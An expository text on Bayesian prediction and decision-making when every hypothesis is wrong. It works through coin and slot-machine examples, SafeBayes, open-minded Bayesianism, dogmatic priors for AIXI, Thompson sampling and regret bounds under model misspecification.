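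The theorem concerns the hypotheses that fit best so far, which may keep changing, and it does not determine which near-minimiser gets the weight. Fudenberg and colleagues illustrate this with the coin biases 1/4 and 3/4 on an alternating sequence that begins with heads. After every odd flip, heads lead by one and 3/4 fits best, but the odds for it are only 3 to 1. After every even flip, the odds are level again. The posterior alternates forever, and the odds never exceed 3 to 1 however many flips are observed.

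### Three coins without a winner

Suppose the coin is fair and the agent gives equal prior weights to the same two hypotheses, 1/4 and 3/4. The two tie for the lowest expected loss in the class, at 0.837 nats per flip, against 0.693 for the true bias. The log odds in favor of 3/4 rise by ln 3 with each head and fall by ln 3 with each tail, so they follow a symmetric random walk. With probability 1, such a walk reaches every level, positive and negative, infinitely often. The odds are 59,049 to 1 for 3/4 whenever heads lead by ten, and the same for 1/4 whenever tails lead by ten, so the agent becomes nearly certain of each false hypothesis infinitely often. The expected wait for the lead to switch is infinite, so the agent may appear to have settled on one hypothesis long before it switches to the other.

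After 10,000 flips, one side of the coin typically leads by about 80, and the agent mistakenly treats this chance lead as evidence. By then it has lost about 8,330 nats, compared with 6,931 for an agent that ignored the data and kept predicting 1/2. This does not violate the mixture inequality, because neither hypothesis does noticeably better than the agent.

An exact tie is a special case, but a near-tie can look like one for a long time. If the bias is 0.51, the hypothesis 3/4 gains an average of 0.022 nats per flip over 1/4 and eventually stays ahead permanently. But after 2,500 flips, the expected lead of heads is 50, about one standard deviation, so the agent may well still favour 1/4. Adding the hypothesis 1/2 to the class solves the problem. Even with a prior weight of one in a million, it limits the agent's excess loss over the true bias to 13.8 nats.

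**No stable average.** Now suppose the coin lands in blocks of 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on, each twice as long as the last. The overall frequency of heads swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever. The average loss of the hypothesis 3/4 swings between about 0.65 and 1.02 nats, the average loss of 1/4 swings the opposite way, and neither converges. No hypothesis has the lowest average loss, even in the weakest sense. The posterior odds also swing, by a larger factor each time. After ten blocks there have been 341 heads and 682 tails, so the odds for 1/4 are 3^341 to 1. The next block is 1,024 heads, and the first 341 of them bring the odds back to even.

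A richer set of biases doesn't help much. An agent that starts with a uniform prior over all biases predicts by Laplace's rule, which gives heads a probability of (number of heads + 1)/(number of flips + 2). After the tenth block this is 342/1025, or about 1/3, and the next block is a run of 1,024 heads. The probability doesn't reach 1/2 until 341 of them have come up. The same error occurs in every block and lasts longer each time, and the agent loses about 654 nats over the first ten blocks. The hypothesis that each flip repeats the previous one with probability 0.99, which is outside the class, would have lost about 52.

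These data violate Shalizi's first condition, that averages converge. He suggests this condition could perhaps be weakened, but finds it hard to see how Bayesian updating could succeed if the past performance of hypotheses were no guide to the future. The theorem of Fudenberg and colleagues still applies. At the end of each block, the posterior has concentrated on the biases that fit the data so far, which are wrong for the next block.

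**A best loss that no hypothesis attains.** Finally, suppose the coin is fair and the hypotheses are the biases 1/2 + 1/k for k = 3, 4, 5 and so on. Each hypothesis has an excess loss of about 2/k² nats per flip over the true bias, so it eventually loses to those with larger k. The lowest possible loss is 0.693 nats per flip, and the hypotheses get arbitrarily close to it, but none reaches it. The posterior weight of each hypothesis therefore goes to zero, and the agent never settles on one.

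The agent's predictions are nevertheless excellent. If the prior weight of k is 2/(k(k−1)), the hypothesis k = 141 has a weight of about 1/9,870. By the mixture inequality, the agent then loses at most 9.2 nats more than this hypothesis. Over 10,000 flips, the hypothesis is expected to lose 1 nat more than the true bias. The agent's expected excess loss over the true bias is therefore at most 10.2 nats, or about 0.001 per flip.

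Shalizi works through a richer case of the same kind. The source has a hidden switch with two positions. When the switch is open, the source outputs 0 and the switch stays open, or it outputs 1 and the switch closes, with equal probability. When the switch is closed, the source always outputs 1 and the switch reopens. The 1s therefore come in blocks of even length. The agent considers every rule that predicts the next symbol from the last k symbols, for any finite k, as long as the rule gives both symbols positive probability. No such rule is true, because the next output depends on whether the current run of 1s is odd or even, and the run can be longer than k. Increasing k always improves prediction, so the posterior keeps shifting towards rules with larger k, and the agent's next-step probabilities converge to the true ones. Yet the agent never learns some simple facts about the source.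 For example, the pattern 0, 1, 0 cannot occur, since it contains an isolated 1, but every rule gives it positive probability, and so does the agent.

The lack of a best hypothesis has very different consequences in these examples. With the fair coin and the biases 1/2 + 1/k, it affects only arguments that need the posterior to stop changing. With the tie and the doubling blocks, the agent's predictions also suffer, and a better hypothesis would help.

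### Good predictions from a posterior full of bad hypotheses

The mixture can also predict better than every hypothesis in it. Shalizi, crediting Scott Page, points out that the mixture's loss is never more than the average loss of its members, and that the difference grows as their predictions diverge. For example, an equal mixture of the biases 1/4 and 3/4 gives the correct probability of heads for a fair coin, 1/2. This is useful if only the predictions matter, but it can lead the posterior to favour bad hypotheses that happen to complement each other.

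Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen demonstrated this in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models, and a Proposal for Repairing It* (2017) by simulating regression problems, in which the agent predicts a number from a list of input variables. Every model in the class assumed that the noise had the same variance everywhere. In the data, about half the points had no noise and sat exactly at the origin, while the rest were noisy. The class contained the true relation between inputs and output, so only its assumption about the noise was wrong. Yet as the sample grew, the posterior moved to models that included more and more irrelevant variables and predicted the output less well.

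The models with many variables made nearly the same predictions at the origin and different ones elsewhere. Their mixture was therefore narrow where the data had no noise and wide where the data were noisy, a shape that no single model in the class could produce. This gave the mixture a lower log loss than the best single model, an effect that Grünwald and van Ommen call *hypercompression*. It is consistent with the mixture inequality, which only limits how much worse than its best hypothesis the agent can do in log loss. But the individual models with high posterior weight were poor, and so was the centre of the agent's predictions, which log loss does not score separately.

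A coin can show the same effect. Suppose the coin is fair, and the agent gives a prior weight of 1/2 to the hypothesis that heads has probability 0.6. It spreads the other half evenly over hypotheses that each list an infinite sequence of heads and tails and give probability 0.9 to the listed outcome on every flip. In the long run, any one of these sequence hypotheses is right half the time and loses 1.204 nats per flip, against 0.714 for the hypothesis 0.6. But as a group their predictions cancel out and give heads a probability of exactly 1/2, which loses only 0.693. After 1,000 flips with 500 heads, the odds in favour of the group are more than 700 million to one.

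By then, nearly all the weight in the group is on sequences that agree with about 90% of the past flips. They matched those flips by luck and will agree with only half of the future ones. An agent that predicts with the whole mixture does very well, but one that picks a single hypothesis from the posterior and relies on it does very badly. This is also a case where infinitely many hypotheses together outweigh one that beats each of them individually.

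As a remedy, Grünwald and van Ommen propose updating with a learning rate η below 1, which means raising each likelihood to the power η. In the coin example, η = 1/2 is enough to reverse the outcome. After 100 flips with 50 heads, the odds are about 25,000 to 1 in favour of the hypothesis 0.6. Lucky sequences gain their weight from extreme likelihoods, and taking the square root reduces this advantage more than it lowers the standing of a hypothesis that does moderately well throughout.

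Their method, SafeBayes, chooses η from the data. For each candidate value, it adds up the log loss the agent would expect from predicting each observation with a single hypothesis drawn from its posterior at the time, then picks the value with the lowest total. In the coin example, this loss approaches 1.204 nats per flip at η = 1 and 0.714 at η = 1/2, so SafeBayes would choose the lower rate. Its results in the regression experiments were encouraging.

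A lower rate can make forecasts worse. At η = 1/2, the agent in the coin example ends up predicting heads with probability 0.6 and loses 0.02 nats per flip more than the ordinary Bayesian agent. Whether this is acceptable depends on whether the agent needs a good hypothesis or only good forecasts. A lower rate also doesn't resolve a tie. With the biases 1/4 and 3/4 and a fair coin, a fixed η makes each step of the random walk smaller, but the walk still visits every level. Bervoets, Faure and Renou also study departures from Bayes' rule in Berk's setting, where none of the agent's models may be exactly right. They identify a way such departures can benefit an agent that learns alone, whereas earlier examples of a benefit relied on other people's strategic responses.

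### Errors that log loss does not reveal

MIRI gives no examples of the other failures on its list of what can go wrong without realizability, but they are easy to construct.

*Calibration* means that events the agent gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. In the tie, the agent is not calibrated, because it spends most of its time giving heads a probability close to 1/4 or close to 3/4, and heads comes up half the time whichever of the two it gives. Unlike Kusum's predictor, this agent has no hypothesis that copies its forecasts and corrects them.

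Estimates of a mean can be wrong by any amount, because log loss depends on the probabilities assigned to outcomes and not on how large the outcomes are. Suppose a lottery ticket pays a million with probability one in a million, and otherwise pays 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its mean payout is about 1.5. Under the first of two hypotheses, the chance of the big prize is one in a billion, but the small payouts have the right relative odds. Under the second, the chance of the big prize is right, but 1 comes up 51% of the time among the small payouts. The excess loss is about 0.000006 nats per ticket for the first hypothesis and about 0.0002 for the second, so the posterior concentrates on the first, under which the mean is about 0.5. If the prize were a billion, the posterior would be the same, but the estimated mean would be 1.5 and the true mean about 1,000.

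A hidden variable is a quantity that the agent infers but never observes. For example, 100 thermometers in a room might each have their own random error of about one degree, plus a shared error of about one degree. An agent whose hypotheses allow only independent errors averages the readings and concludes that it knows the temperature to within about 0.1 degrees, but it is off by about one degree. It would still predict the reading of another thermometer of the same kind well, because that thermometer has the same shared error.

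A hypothesis that predicts well can also be wrong about causes. A falling barometer precedes storms because low air pressure causes both. If no hypothesis in the class includes air pressure, one in which the barometer's fall causes the storm may predict the weather as well as the truth does. Its error would matter only if someone interfered with the barometer, for example by holding the needle in place to prevent a storm.

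### Adding hypotheses later

An agent that has left the truth out of its hypothesis class could try to add it later. Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn developed this idea as *open-minded Bayesianism*. Their agent starts with a few explicit hypotheses and adds others as people propose them. In *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) asked whether such an agent is certain to converge to the truth once someone has proposed the true hypothesis. They examined *weak merger*, the guarantee that, with probability 1, the agent's probabilities for the next observation converge to the true ones.

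The guarantee still holds if only finitely many hypotheses ever arrive. After the last arrival, the agent is an ordinary Bayesian with the truth in its class, and its predictions merge with the true probabilities in the strong sense, which covers the entire future. But if false hypotheses never stop arriving, the guarantee fails for every version that Wenmackers and Romeijn proposed.

In the simplest version, the agent can give a new hypothesis any posterior weight. Suppose the true probability of heads is 0.9 and the agent already has a hypothesis that assigns heads this probability. Every so often, someone proposes a new hypothesis that assigns probability 1 to tails on the next flip, and the agent gives it a weight of 0.2. Each time, the agent's probability of tails is at least 0.2 when it should be 0.1, and this error recurs forever.

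In another version, the agent reserves part of its prior weight for hypotheses nobody has thought of yet, and each newcomer's prior weight must come from this reserve. The agent then updates that weight on all the past data. A newcomer designed to fit the past can overcome this limit. After 30 flips of a fair coin, the true hypothesis has given the data a probability of 2^(−30), while a newcomer tailored to those flips gives them a probability of 1. Even if the newcomer's prior weight is only 2^(−20), about one in a million, the odds for it against the true hypothesis are at least 1,000 to 1. If it is wrong about the next flip, so is the agent. The newcomer soon loses its weight, but after a longer wait another can arrive with an even better fit to the past. Sterkenburg and de Heide show that this can make it certain that the agent never converges.

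The guarantee for a true hypothesis fails here because the supermartingale argument requires the rivals to be fixed in advance. A rival written after the flips can have a likelihood ratio of 2^30 against the truth without any luck. The mixture inequality doesn't protect the agent either, because the agent made its earlier predictions without that rival's forecasts.

Sterkenburg and de Heide's solution, which they call *forward-looking*, borrows a device from online learning. When a new hypothesis arrives, the agent treats it as if it had given the past data the same probability as the agent itself did. The hypothesis's posterior weight on arrival therefore equals the prior weight that the agent takes from the reserve, regardless of how well the hypothesis fits the past data. With this change, the agent's predictions converge to the truth once the true hypothesis is in the class, however many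 false ones follow. They conjecture, but have not proved, that strong merger also holds.

It is easiest to see why the proposal works in a preliminary version, where the agent has a limited total of posterior weight to give to new hypotheses. If a new hypothesis receives weight p, every existing one keeps a fraction 1 − p of its own weight. If the new hypotheses receive 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, an existing hypothesis keeps at least 57% of the weight it would otherwise have had, however many arrive. This adds at most 0.55 nats to the agent's regret relative to that hypothesis. If each new hypothesis received 10% instead, 50 of them would add 5.3 nats, and the total would grow without limit as more arrived.

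This calculation doesn't assume that the hypothesis is true, so it bounds the agent's loss relative to any hypothesis, true or false, from the moment the agent adds it. This matters when the environment is too complex for anyone to describe exactly, because the agent will then never add the true hypothesis. In the doubling-blocks example, an agent that considers only fixed biases might add, after the tenth block, the hypothesis that each flip repeats the last with probability 0.99. If the agent gives this hypothesis a weight of 1/4 and adds no others, its total loss over all later flips will be at most 1.39 nats more than that of the hypothesis. The agent still needs a way to notice that its current hypotheses are failing and to come up with a better one, which open-minded Bayesianism does not provide.

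## Why do guarantees for prediction not carry over to action?

If the true environment μ has a small prior weight π(μ), a predicting agent loses little extra, because the mixture inequality limits the addition to its total loss to the logarithm of 1/π(μ). An acting agent can lose in proportion to 1/π(μ) itself. A predicting agent sees what happened whatever it predicted, but an acting agent sees only the results of the actions it took. If it wrongly believes that an action is bad, it may never take that action and so never discover the mistake.

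### Adding a logarithm or dividing by a weight

When the prior does include μ, an agent's regret in μ is at most its Bayesian regret divided by π(μ). A class of environments is *learnable* if some family of policies, one for each planning horizon, has average regret that goes to zero in every member of the class as the horizon grows. A *Bayes-optimal* policy minimises Bayesian regret. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* includes a short proof that Bayes-optimal policies learn any learnable countable class whose members all have positive prior weight. The family that learns the class has average Bayesian regret that goes to zero, and the Bayes-optimal policies have no more. Since π(μ) stays fixed as the horizon grows, dividing by it shows that their average regret in μ also goes to zero.

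Slot-machine environments form a learnable class, and so do environments with finitely many hidden states in which the agent can always get from any state to any other. As a rule of thumb, a class is learnable if no short run of mistakes does too much harm in any of its environments.

The weight π(μ) stops mattering only in the limit. If π(μ) is 2^(−20), about one in a million, a predicting agent's total log loss exceeds that of μ by at most 13.9 nats. For an acting agent, the bound on regret in μ is 1,048,576 times the Bayesian regret.

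An agent's regret in the true environment can be larger than its Bayesian regret by this full factor. Suppose again that machine A always pays 1/2 and machine B pays 1 on heads and nothing on tails. The agent gives a weight of 2^(−20) to heads having probability 3/4 and the remaining weight to 1/4. It will play for a million rounds, and it sees the coin only when it plays B. If the coin is the bad one, which the agent thinks is almost certain, even a single play of B loses 1/4 in expected reward. If the coin is the good one, B can gain at most 250,000 over A, but the agent weights that gain by 2^(−20), which makes it 0.238. This is less than the 1/4 lost by trying B once, so the Bayes-optimal policy never plays B. Its Bayesian regret is 0.238, and its regret when the coin is good is 250,000, exactly 2^20 times as much.

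If the agent could see how the coin landed in every round, whichever machine it played, the same prior would hardly matter. If the coin were the good one, the two hypotheses would be about equally likely after 25 flips.

*Thompson sampling* explores more. The agent draws a hypothesis at random from its posterior and acts as if that hypothesis were true, so it tries B now and then, however small the weight of the good coin. But a small weight still leads to high regret. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (Cai, Namkoong and colleagues, 2024) cites a result of Liu and Li that the total regret over T rounds scales as √(T/ρ) when the truth has a small prior weight ρ. For ρ = 2^(−20) this is 1,024√T, which is less than T only when T exceeds about a million.

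### Traps

If the class is not learnable, even a large prior weight on the truth does not guarantee low regret. The standard example has two environments. In the first, going left on the first move leads to heaven, where the agent gets the maximum reward forever, and going right leads to hell, where it gets nothing forever. In the second, the directions are reversed. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a policy that goes left with probability q has an average regret of 1 − q in the first environment and q in the second, so its average regret is at least 1/2 in one of them, however long the horizon.

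If the agent gives the two environments equal weight, its prediction loss is 0.693 nats on the first observation and zero afterwards, because it then knows which environment it is in. But an agent in hell cannot use this knowledge to get out. An action whose bad consequences can never be undone is called a *trap*.

A Bayes-optimal agent moves in the direction it considers more likely to lead to heaven, so it goes to hell if the truth has a prior weight of 0.4 and the alternative has 0.6. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* notes that there is no good theory of what agents should do when there may be traps. It describes this as a big open question because the real world is full of traps, the clearest being death. The post therefore considers only learnable classes, which leaves the problem unsolved.

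### Priors that make AIXI obey

AIXI chooses actions to maximise expected discounted reward under a mixture of all computable environments. This class is not learnable, because it includes the heaven and hell environments. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that AIXI's behaviour can depend almost entirely on its prior. For any computable policy, they constructed a *dogmatic prior*, which gives positive weight to every environment in the class but makes AIXI follow that policy as long as the policy's expected future reward stays above a chosen threshold ε.

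The construction starts from an ordinary AIXI mixture ξ, with rewards scaled so that their discounted average lies between 0 and 1. It adds an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows the chosen policy, but sends the agent to hell the first time it deviates. The new mixture gives ν a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2, so the odds in favour of ν are 1/ε to 1. As long as the agent follows the policy, ν and ξ assign the same probability to everything it sees, so these odds stay the same.

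Suppose ε is 0.01. The agent then assigns probability 100/101 to disobedience leading to hell. Otherwise it can get at most 1, so the expected value of disobeying is at most 1/101, or about 0.0099. Obeying is worth more than 0.01, so the agent obeys. If the chosen policy is to play machine A forever, which is worth 1/2, AIXI will never try machine B, even if B gives a reward of 1 every time.

The dogmatic prior barely worsens AIXI's predictions. While the agent obeys, the dogmatic mixture gives each history 0.505 times the probability that ξ gives it, so its total log loss is only 0.683 nats higher than ξ's. The prior also satisfies realizability, since every environment with positive weight in ξ still has positive weight.

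Leike and Hutter also apply the construction to a prediction task, in which the agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit it guesses correctly. A dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on a policy that gets only one bit in three right, which is worse than guessing at random. AIXI does succeed at prediction tasks if it maximizes only its next reward, because the threat of later punishment then can't affect its choices.

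These results also undermine Shane Legg and Hutter's proposed measure of intelligence, which is an agent's expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI scores highest if it uses the same prior as the measure, but with a dogmatic prior its score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum. For Solomonoff's predictor, by contrast, changing the universal computer used to define the prior changes the error bounds only by a constant.

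Leike and Hutter agree that dogmatic priors are unnatural, which is a reason not to choose one, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural prior. One proposal is to require that the universal computer behind the prior and some reference computer can each simulate the other with a short program. This only moves the problem to the choice of the reference computer, and the requirement may not exclude much. For ε = 0.01, simulating the reference computer on the dogmatic one takes at most 7 extra bits. The number of extra bits needed in the other direction depends mainly on the length of the description of the chosen policy and ε, so it is small for a dogmatic prior that favours a simple policy, such as doing nothing.

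Some smaller classes of environments avoid this problem. Leike and Hutter mention ergodic Markov decision processes, in which the agent sees the current state and can always reach any other state, so no environment in the class can punish it permanently. If the agent's effective horizon also grows without limit, the value of the Bayes-optimal policy converges to the best possible value.

### What is proved for AIXI and for Thompson sampling

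If nature draws the environment from AIXI's own prior, no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI. MIRI calls this result fairly trivial, because it is essentially the definition of AIXI. AIXI is also *Pareto optimal*, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. But Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in AIXI's class of environments. Whenever a second policy acts differently from the first, some computable environment gives the second the lowest reward forever and the first the highest, so the second cannot do at least as well in every environment.

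A more informative theorem concerns AIXI's estimate of the future reward from its own policy. If μ has positive prior weight, this estimate converges to the true value with probability 1. The positive weight lets the Blackwell–Dubins theorem apply, so AIXI's predictions about the whole future merge with the truth, given the actions it will take. The convergence result doesn't cover other actions, so a dogmatic AIXI that always plays machine A satisfies it by correctly expecting a reward of 1/2 in every round.

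Thompson sampling has a stronger guarantee. In general environments, the agent draws an environment from its posterior, follows that environment's optimal policy for long enough to cover its effective horizon, and then draws again. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves that if μ belongs to the agent's countable class, the value of this strategy converges to that of the optimal policy.

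Because the prior gives weight to the true environment μ, the agent's predictions converge for the policies that it keeps running, as with AIXI. The prior weight also ensures, with probability 1, that μ's posterior weight does not go to zero, so the agent keeps returning to μ's optimal policy. The agent therefore learns what that policy earns, and the policy must earn the same in every environment that remains plausible. When the agent draws one of these other environments, it follows a policy that earns at least as much in that environment as μ's optimal policy does. The agent keeps running this policy too, so the prediction of what it earns is also accurate in the long run.

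An agent can converge to the optimal value and still fall into a trap, because convergence compares it only with the best policy available from its current situation. Once it is in a trap where every policy has the same value, any policy it follows is optimal. To prove that regret grows more slowly than time, the thesis also assumes that the environment lets the agent recover from its mistakes. Leike and Hutter add that convergence to the optimal value requires excessive exploration. BayesExp, a variant of AIXI with added exploration, achieves a weak form of this convergence, but only by taking actions that it predicts are very likely to be harmful or dangerous.

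### Right about the path taken, wrong about the others

If μ has prior weight zero, the theorems about expected value and Thompson sampling no longer apply. MIRI says nobody knows whether AIXI performs well in that case. The mixture inequality still holds, but it compares two forecasters on the same history. Regret for actions compares the history that occurred with the one that a different policy would have produced, and the agent has no data from that second history.

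Suppose machine A always pays 1/2 and machine B pays 1 with probability 3/4 and nothing otherwise. The agent gives equal weight to two hypotheses:

- A always pays 1/2, and B pays 1 with probability 1/4.
- A always pays 0.4, and B pays 1 with probability 3/4.

Both hypotheses are false. With a long horizon, the Bayes-optimal policy starts by playing A, because a single payout is enough to distinguish them. A pays 1/2, which rules out the second hypothesis, so the agent plays A forever. Its total log loss is 0.693 nats, all from the first round, after which it predicts every payout with certainty. But it earns 1/4 less per round than it would by playing B. The agent rejected the second hypothesis for being slightly wrong about A, even though that hypothesis was right about B and would have led the agent to play B.

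The agent here predicts perfectly along its own path because its surviving hypothesis is true of everything it sees. The hypothesis is wrong about B, and no observation of A can correct that. Extra exploration wouldn't help a strictly Bayesian agent either, because it has already given the second hypothesis a posterior weight of zero, and even a long run of payouts from B could not raise it.

Accurate probabilities for the next outcome are also not enough to decide what is worth exploring. Cai and colleagues compare a fair coin with one that always lands on the same side, when the agent doesn't know which side. The probability of heads on the next flip is 1/2 for both coins, so an agent that considers only the next outcome can't tell them apart. But one flip of the second coin reveals the result of every later flip, while a flip of the fair coin reveals nothing about later flips. If machine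 A always paid 0.6 and machine B paid 1 on heads, playing B once to learn about it would be well worth it if B used the second coin, but a waste if B used the fair one.

### Low regret inside the class, failure outside it

A policy can have low regret throughout a class and still fail outside it, like the one that takes a high-loss action for as long as the observations strictly alternate. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* also describes a version that keeps taking that action even when the observations are slightly noisy, with a limited number of repeats and a small imbalance between the two kinds.

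Broadening the class to include all finite-state environments of the kind described earlier rules out this particular failure. An environment with two hidden states can produce the alternating sequence, so a policy that learns the broader class has to handle alternation well. But another sequence can cause a similar failure. The post's example has one observation at every square-free position and the other everywhere else. A number is square-free if no square larger than 1 divides it, so 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7 are square-free but 4, 8 and 9 are not.

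A finite-state environment can capture part of this pattern, such as the rule that multiples of 4 are never square-free, but not all of it. Each hypothesis in the class therefore gives the full sequence a probability that goes to zero as the sequence gets longer. A policy can take the high-loss action for as long as the observations follow the square-free pattern, and its average regret will still go to zero in every environment in the class. In an environment that actually produces the pattern, the policy never stops taking the high-loss action. (Hypotheses that describe only part of the environment can help here, because a rule about multiples of 4 and 9 already covers most of the exceptions.)

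The danger comes from orderly fatal sequences that arise naturally in the world but have almost no probability under any hypothesis in the class. A random fatal sequence would be of little concern, because the true environment would be very unlikely to produce it.

A regret bound alone does not rule out such contrived policies, though the post suggests that a theory of which algorithms training tends to select might.

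### A Bayes-optimal agent that believes false promises

Bayes-optimal policies are more robust, at least in some settings. Suppose every hypothesis in the class is *oblivious*, meaning that observations do not depend on the agent's actions, and at least one hypothesis gives positive probability to every finite sequence. Then a Bayes-optimal agent never takes an action if some alternative has a lower loss for every observation. Switching to the alternative would reduce its loss now and, according to every hypothesis, would not affect later observations. This holds in any oblivious environment, whether or not it is in the class, so the square-free sequence cannot hurt such an agent.

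The argument fails if some hypotheses are *reactive*, because an action that loses reward now might bring more later. The post shows how a stream of messages could exploit this. The following version adds numbers.

Half of the observations are bad, and each bad one adds 1 to the agent's loss. One of the agent's two actions adds another 0.1 whenever the agent takes it. The true environment is oblivious, meaning that the agent's actions don't affect the observations, so the agent should always take the action without this extra loss. But from round 1,024 the observations spell out an offer in Morse code: if the agent takes the action with the extra loss until round 2,048, all the observations in the next 2,048 rounds will be good. The agent does so, but the promised observations don't come. Instead, a new Morse code message states that the last one was false and makes a similar offer for twice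 as long, and this pattern repeats forever.

Suppose the agent's prior gives weight 1/2 to the hypothesis that the first offer is honest, 1/4 to the hypothesis that the second is the first honest one, 1/8 to the third, and so on. The hypotheses otherwise agree with the true environment. Each broken promise eliminates one hypothesis and leaves the next with half of the remaining weight, so the agent always believes that the current offer is honest with probability 1/2. If the offer requires n rounds of an action that adds 0.1 to the agent's loss each round, complying adds 0.1n. An honest offer would bring 2n rounds without bad observations and reduce the loss by n on average, so the expected reduction is 0.5n. Ignoring discounting, complying therefore looks well worthwhile every time.

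The agent eventually stops accepting offers because it discounts the distant reward too heavily. Suppose it values each round at 0.999999 times the round before, so its effective horizon is about a million rounds. The last offer it accepts begins at round 2^20 and ends at round 2^21. By then it has taken the action with less immediate reward for about two million rounds, which account for 88% of the total weight it gives to all rounds. A more patient agent accepts longer offers, so average regret does not go to zero as the horizon grows.

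The agent predicts very well throughout. It has believed eleven false promises, and each one added ln 2 nats to its log loss. Over about two million rounds, its total loss is only 7.6 nats higher than if it had predicted with the true environment.

The class also has no traps. Under each hypothesis, the messages matter for only a finite number of rounds, so the average regret of always taking the cheaper action goes to zero. The class is therefore learnable, and the Bayes-optimal policies learn it. The failure occurs because the true environment, in which no offer is ever honest, has zero prior weight.

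This prior is as contrived as the policies in the earlier examples. It treats the messages as probably true and gives almost no weight to other explanations of them. A prior that favours simple hypotheses might give at least as much weight to the possibility that the reward comes only if the agent refuses. The post leaves open whether a reward-maximising agent with a Solomonoff-style prior, restricted to programs without traps, would learn to take the action that loses less reward in every oblivious environment. Solomonoff's predictor learns the rule for the even bits of a sequence whatever the odd bits contain, which is some evidence that the agent would too. But that result covers only prediction, and the prospect of a large future reward could change how the agent acts.

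### An arm that the agent almost never tries

Cai and colleagues give an example with a less strange prior. There are two kinds of slot machine. A safe machine pays 1 with probability 1/2. A risky machine pays 1 with probability 3/4 if it is good and 1/4 if it is bad, and good and bad ones are equally common. The agent uses Thompson sampling for T rounds. It knows all of this except how common the good risky machines are, and its prior gives each risky machine a probability of only 1/T² of being good.

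Suppose an agent chooses between one safe and one risky machine for T = 1,000 rounds. In each round, it plays the risky machine only if it draws the hypothesis that this machine is good, which has a probability of one in a million. That probability doesn't change until the agent plays the risky machine, because it learns nothing about the machine before then. The chance that it ever plays the machine is therefore about one in a thousand. If the machine is good, the agent almost certainly loses 1/4 per round, or 250 in total.

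If the agent only had to predict the risky machine's payouts, and saw all of them, the same prior would do little harm. The correct hypothesis has a weight of 1/T², so by the mixture inequality the agent would lose at most 2 ln T nats more in total than that hypothesis. This bound is 13.8 nats for T = 1,000 and only doubles to 27.6 nats for T = 1,000,000, while the loss from acting would still be about 1/4 in every round.

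Cai and colleagues call this prior misspecified because its weights do not match how often good machines occur. Under a stricter definition, a prior is misspecified only if it gives the truth zero weight, and this one never does. The example is consistent with the standard theorems, which show that Thompson sampling has low regret for any fixed prior that does not exclude the truth. Those theorems hold the problem and the prior fixed as the number of rounds grows, whereas in this example the weight of the truth shrinks as the horizon grows, so there are never enough rounds for the data to correct it.

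The same paper also proves a positive result in which good predictions do lead to good actions. Let L be the model's excess log loss per machine over the true distribution, counting all the payouts that the machine would produce in T rounds. With K machines, the average regret per round of Thompson sampling is at most

√(K ln K/(2T)) + √(KL/2).

The bound is an average over problems drawn from the true distribution. It assumes that the machines are independent and that the order of a machine's payouts carries no information, but the model can be wrong in any way. With two machines and L = 0.01 nats, the second term is 0.1 per round, and it doesn't shrink as T grows unless L also shrinks.

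This is possible because L measures predictions for every machine, including those the agent never plays. In the example, if each machine is equally likely to be safe or risky, L is about 3.1 nats for T = 1,000. The bound then exceeds 1, the largest regret possible in a round. An agent that plays only safe machines would see no sign of a problem, because its excess log loss on the payouts it observes is zero.

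## What regret bounds remain when every model is wrong?

An agent whose models are all wrong can still have a regret bound for its actions, but a weaker one. One kind of bound keeps the models and adds a term for their error, which usually grows in proportion to time. Another kind does without the models and guarantees only that the agent will do nearly as well as the best policy on a fixed list.

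### Paying for model error

Suppose that each model in a class predicts the average reward of every action. A model's error is the largest gap between its prediction and the true average, over all actions and, if there are contexts or states, over all of those as well. The *misspecification* of the class, ζ, is the error of its most accurate model. If the class contains the truth, ζ is zero. Ignoring constants and the complexity of the class, a typical regret bound over T rounds is

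√T + ζT.

The comparator is still the best policy for the true environment, whether or not it is optimal under any model in the class. With ζ = 0.01, both terms equal 100 after 10,000 rounds. After a million rounds, the first is 1,000 and the second is 10,000. The bound on average regret never falls below 0.01 per round.

The usual proof relies on optimism. The agent keeps every model that fits the data about as well as the best one, with a tolerance that allows for both noise and an error of ζ, so the most accurate model stays in the set with high probability. The agent then takes the action with the highest reward predicted by any remaining model. This prediction is at most ζ below the true reward of the best action. The actual reward may fall short of the prediction, but a large shortfall shrinks the set, so the total shortfall from lack of data is of order √T. An error of order ζ remains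 in every round, however much data the agent collects.

*On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Yang, 2023) proves a bound of this form for tasks with T episodes of H steps each, with both terms multiplied by a polynomial in H and the complexity of the class. It also gives a version of its algorithm that doesn't require ζ as an input.

An agent with only a few actions and no contexts doesn't need such a bound, because it can ignore its models and use the upper confidence bound algorithm, whose regret is of order √(KT) for K actions. With ζ = 0.01, this is less than ζT once T exceeds 10,000K. Models are useful when there are too many actions or situations to try each one separately, but their errors can also do the most damage then.

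### A small error can hide a large loss

In a *linear model*, each action has a known list of numbers, its feature vector, and the predicted reward is the inner product of that vector with an unknown parameter vector. Suppose each of a million actions has a random feature vector with 10,000 coordinates of 0.01 or −0.01. In so many dimensions, random vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the inner product of any two is almost certainly below 0.1 in size, while each vector's inner product with itself is 1.

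Now suppose one secret action has a reward of 0.1 and all the others have a reward of 0. If the parameter vector is 0.1 times the secret action's feature vector, the model predicts exactly 0.1 for that action and between −0.01 and 0.01 for every other. So ζ is at most 0.01, whichever action is secret. But the agent sees only zeros until it tries that action, which takes about half a million rounds on average, and it loses 0.1, or ten times ζ, in each of those rounds. If the rewards were exactly linear, the agent could learn all of them from 10,000 well-chosen trials.

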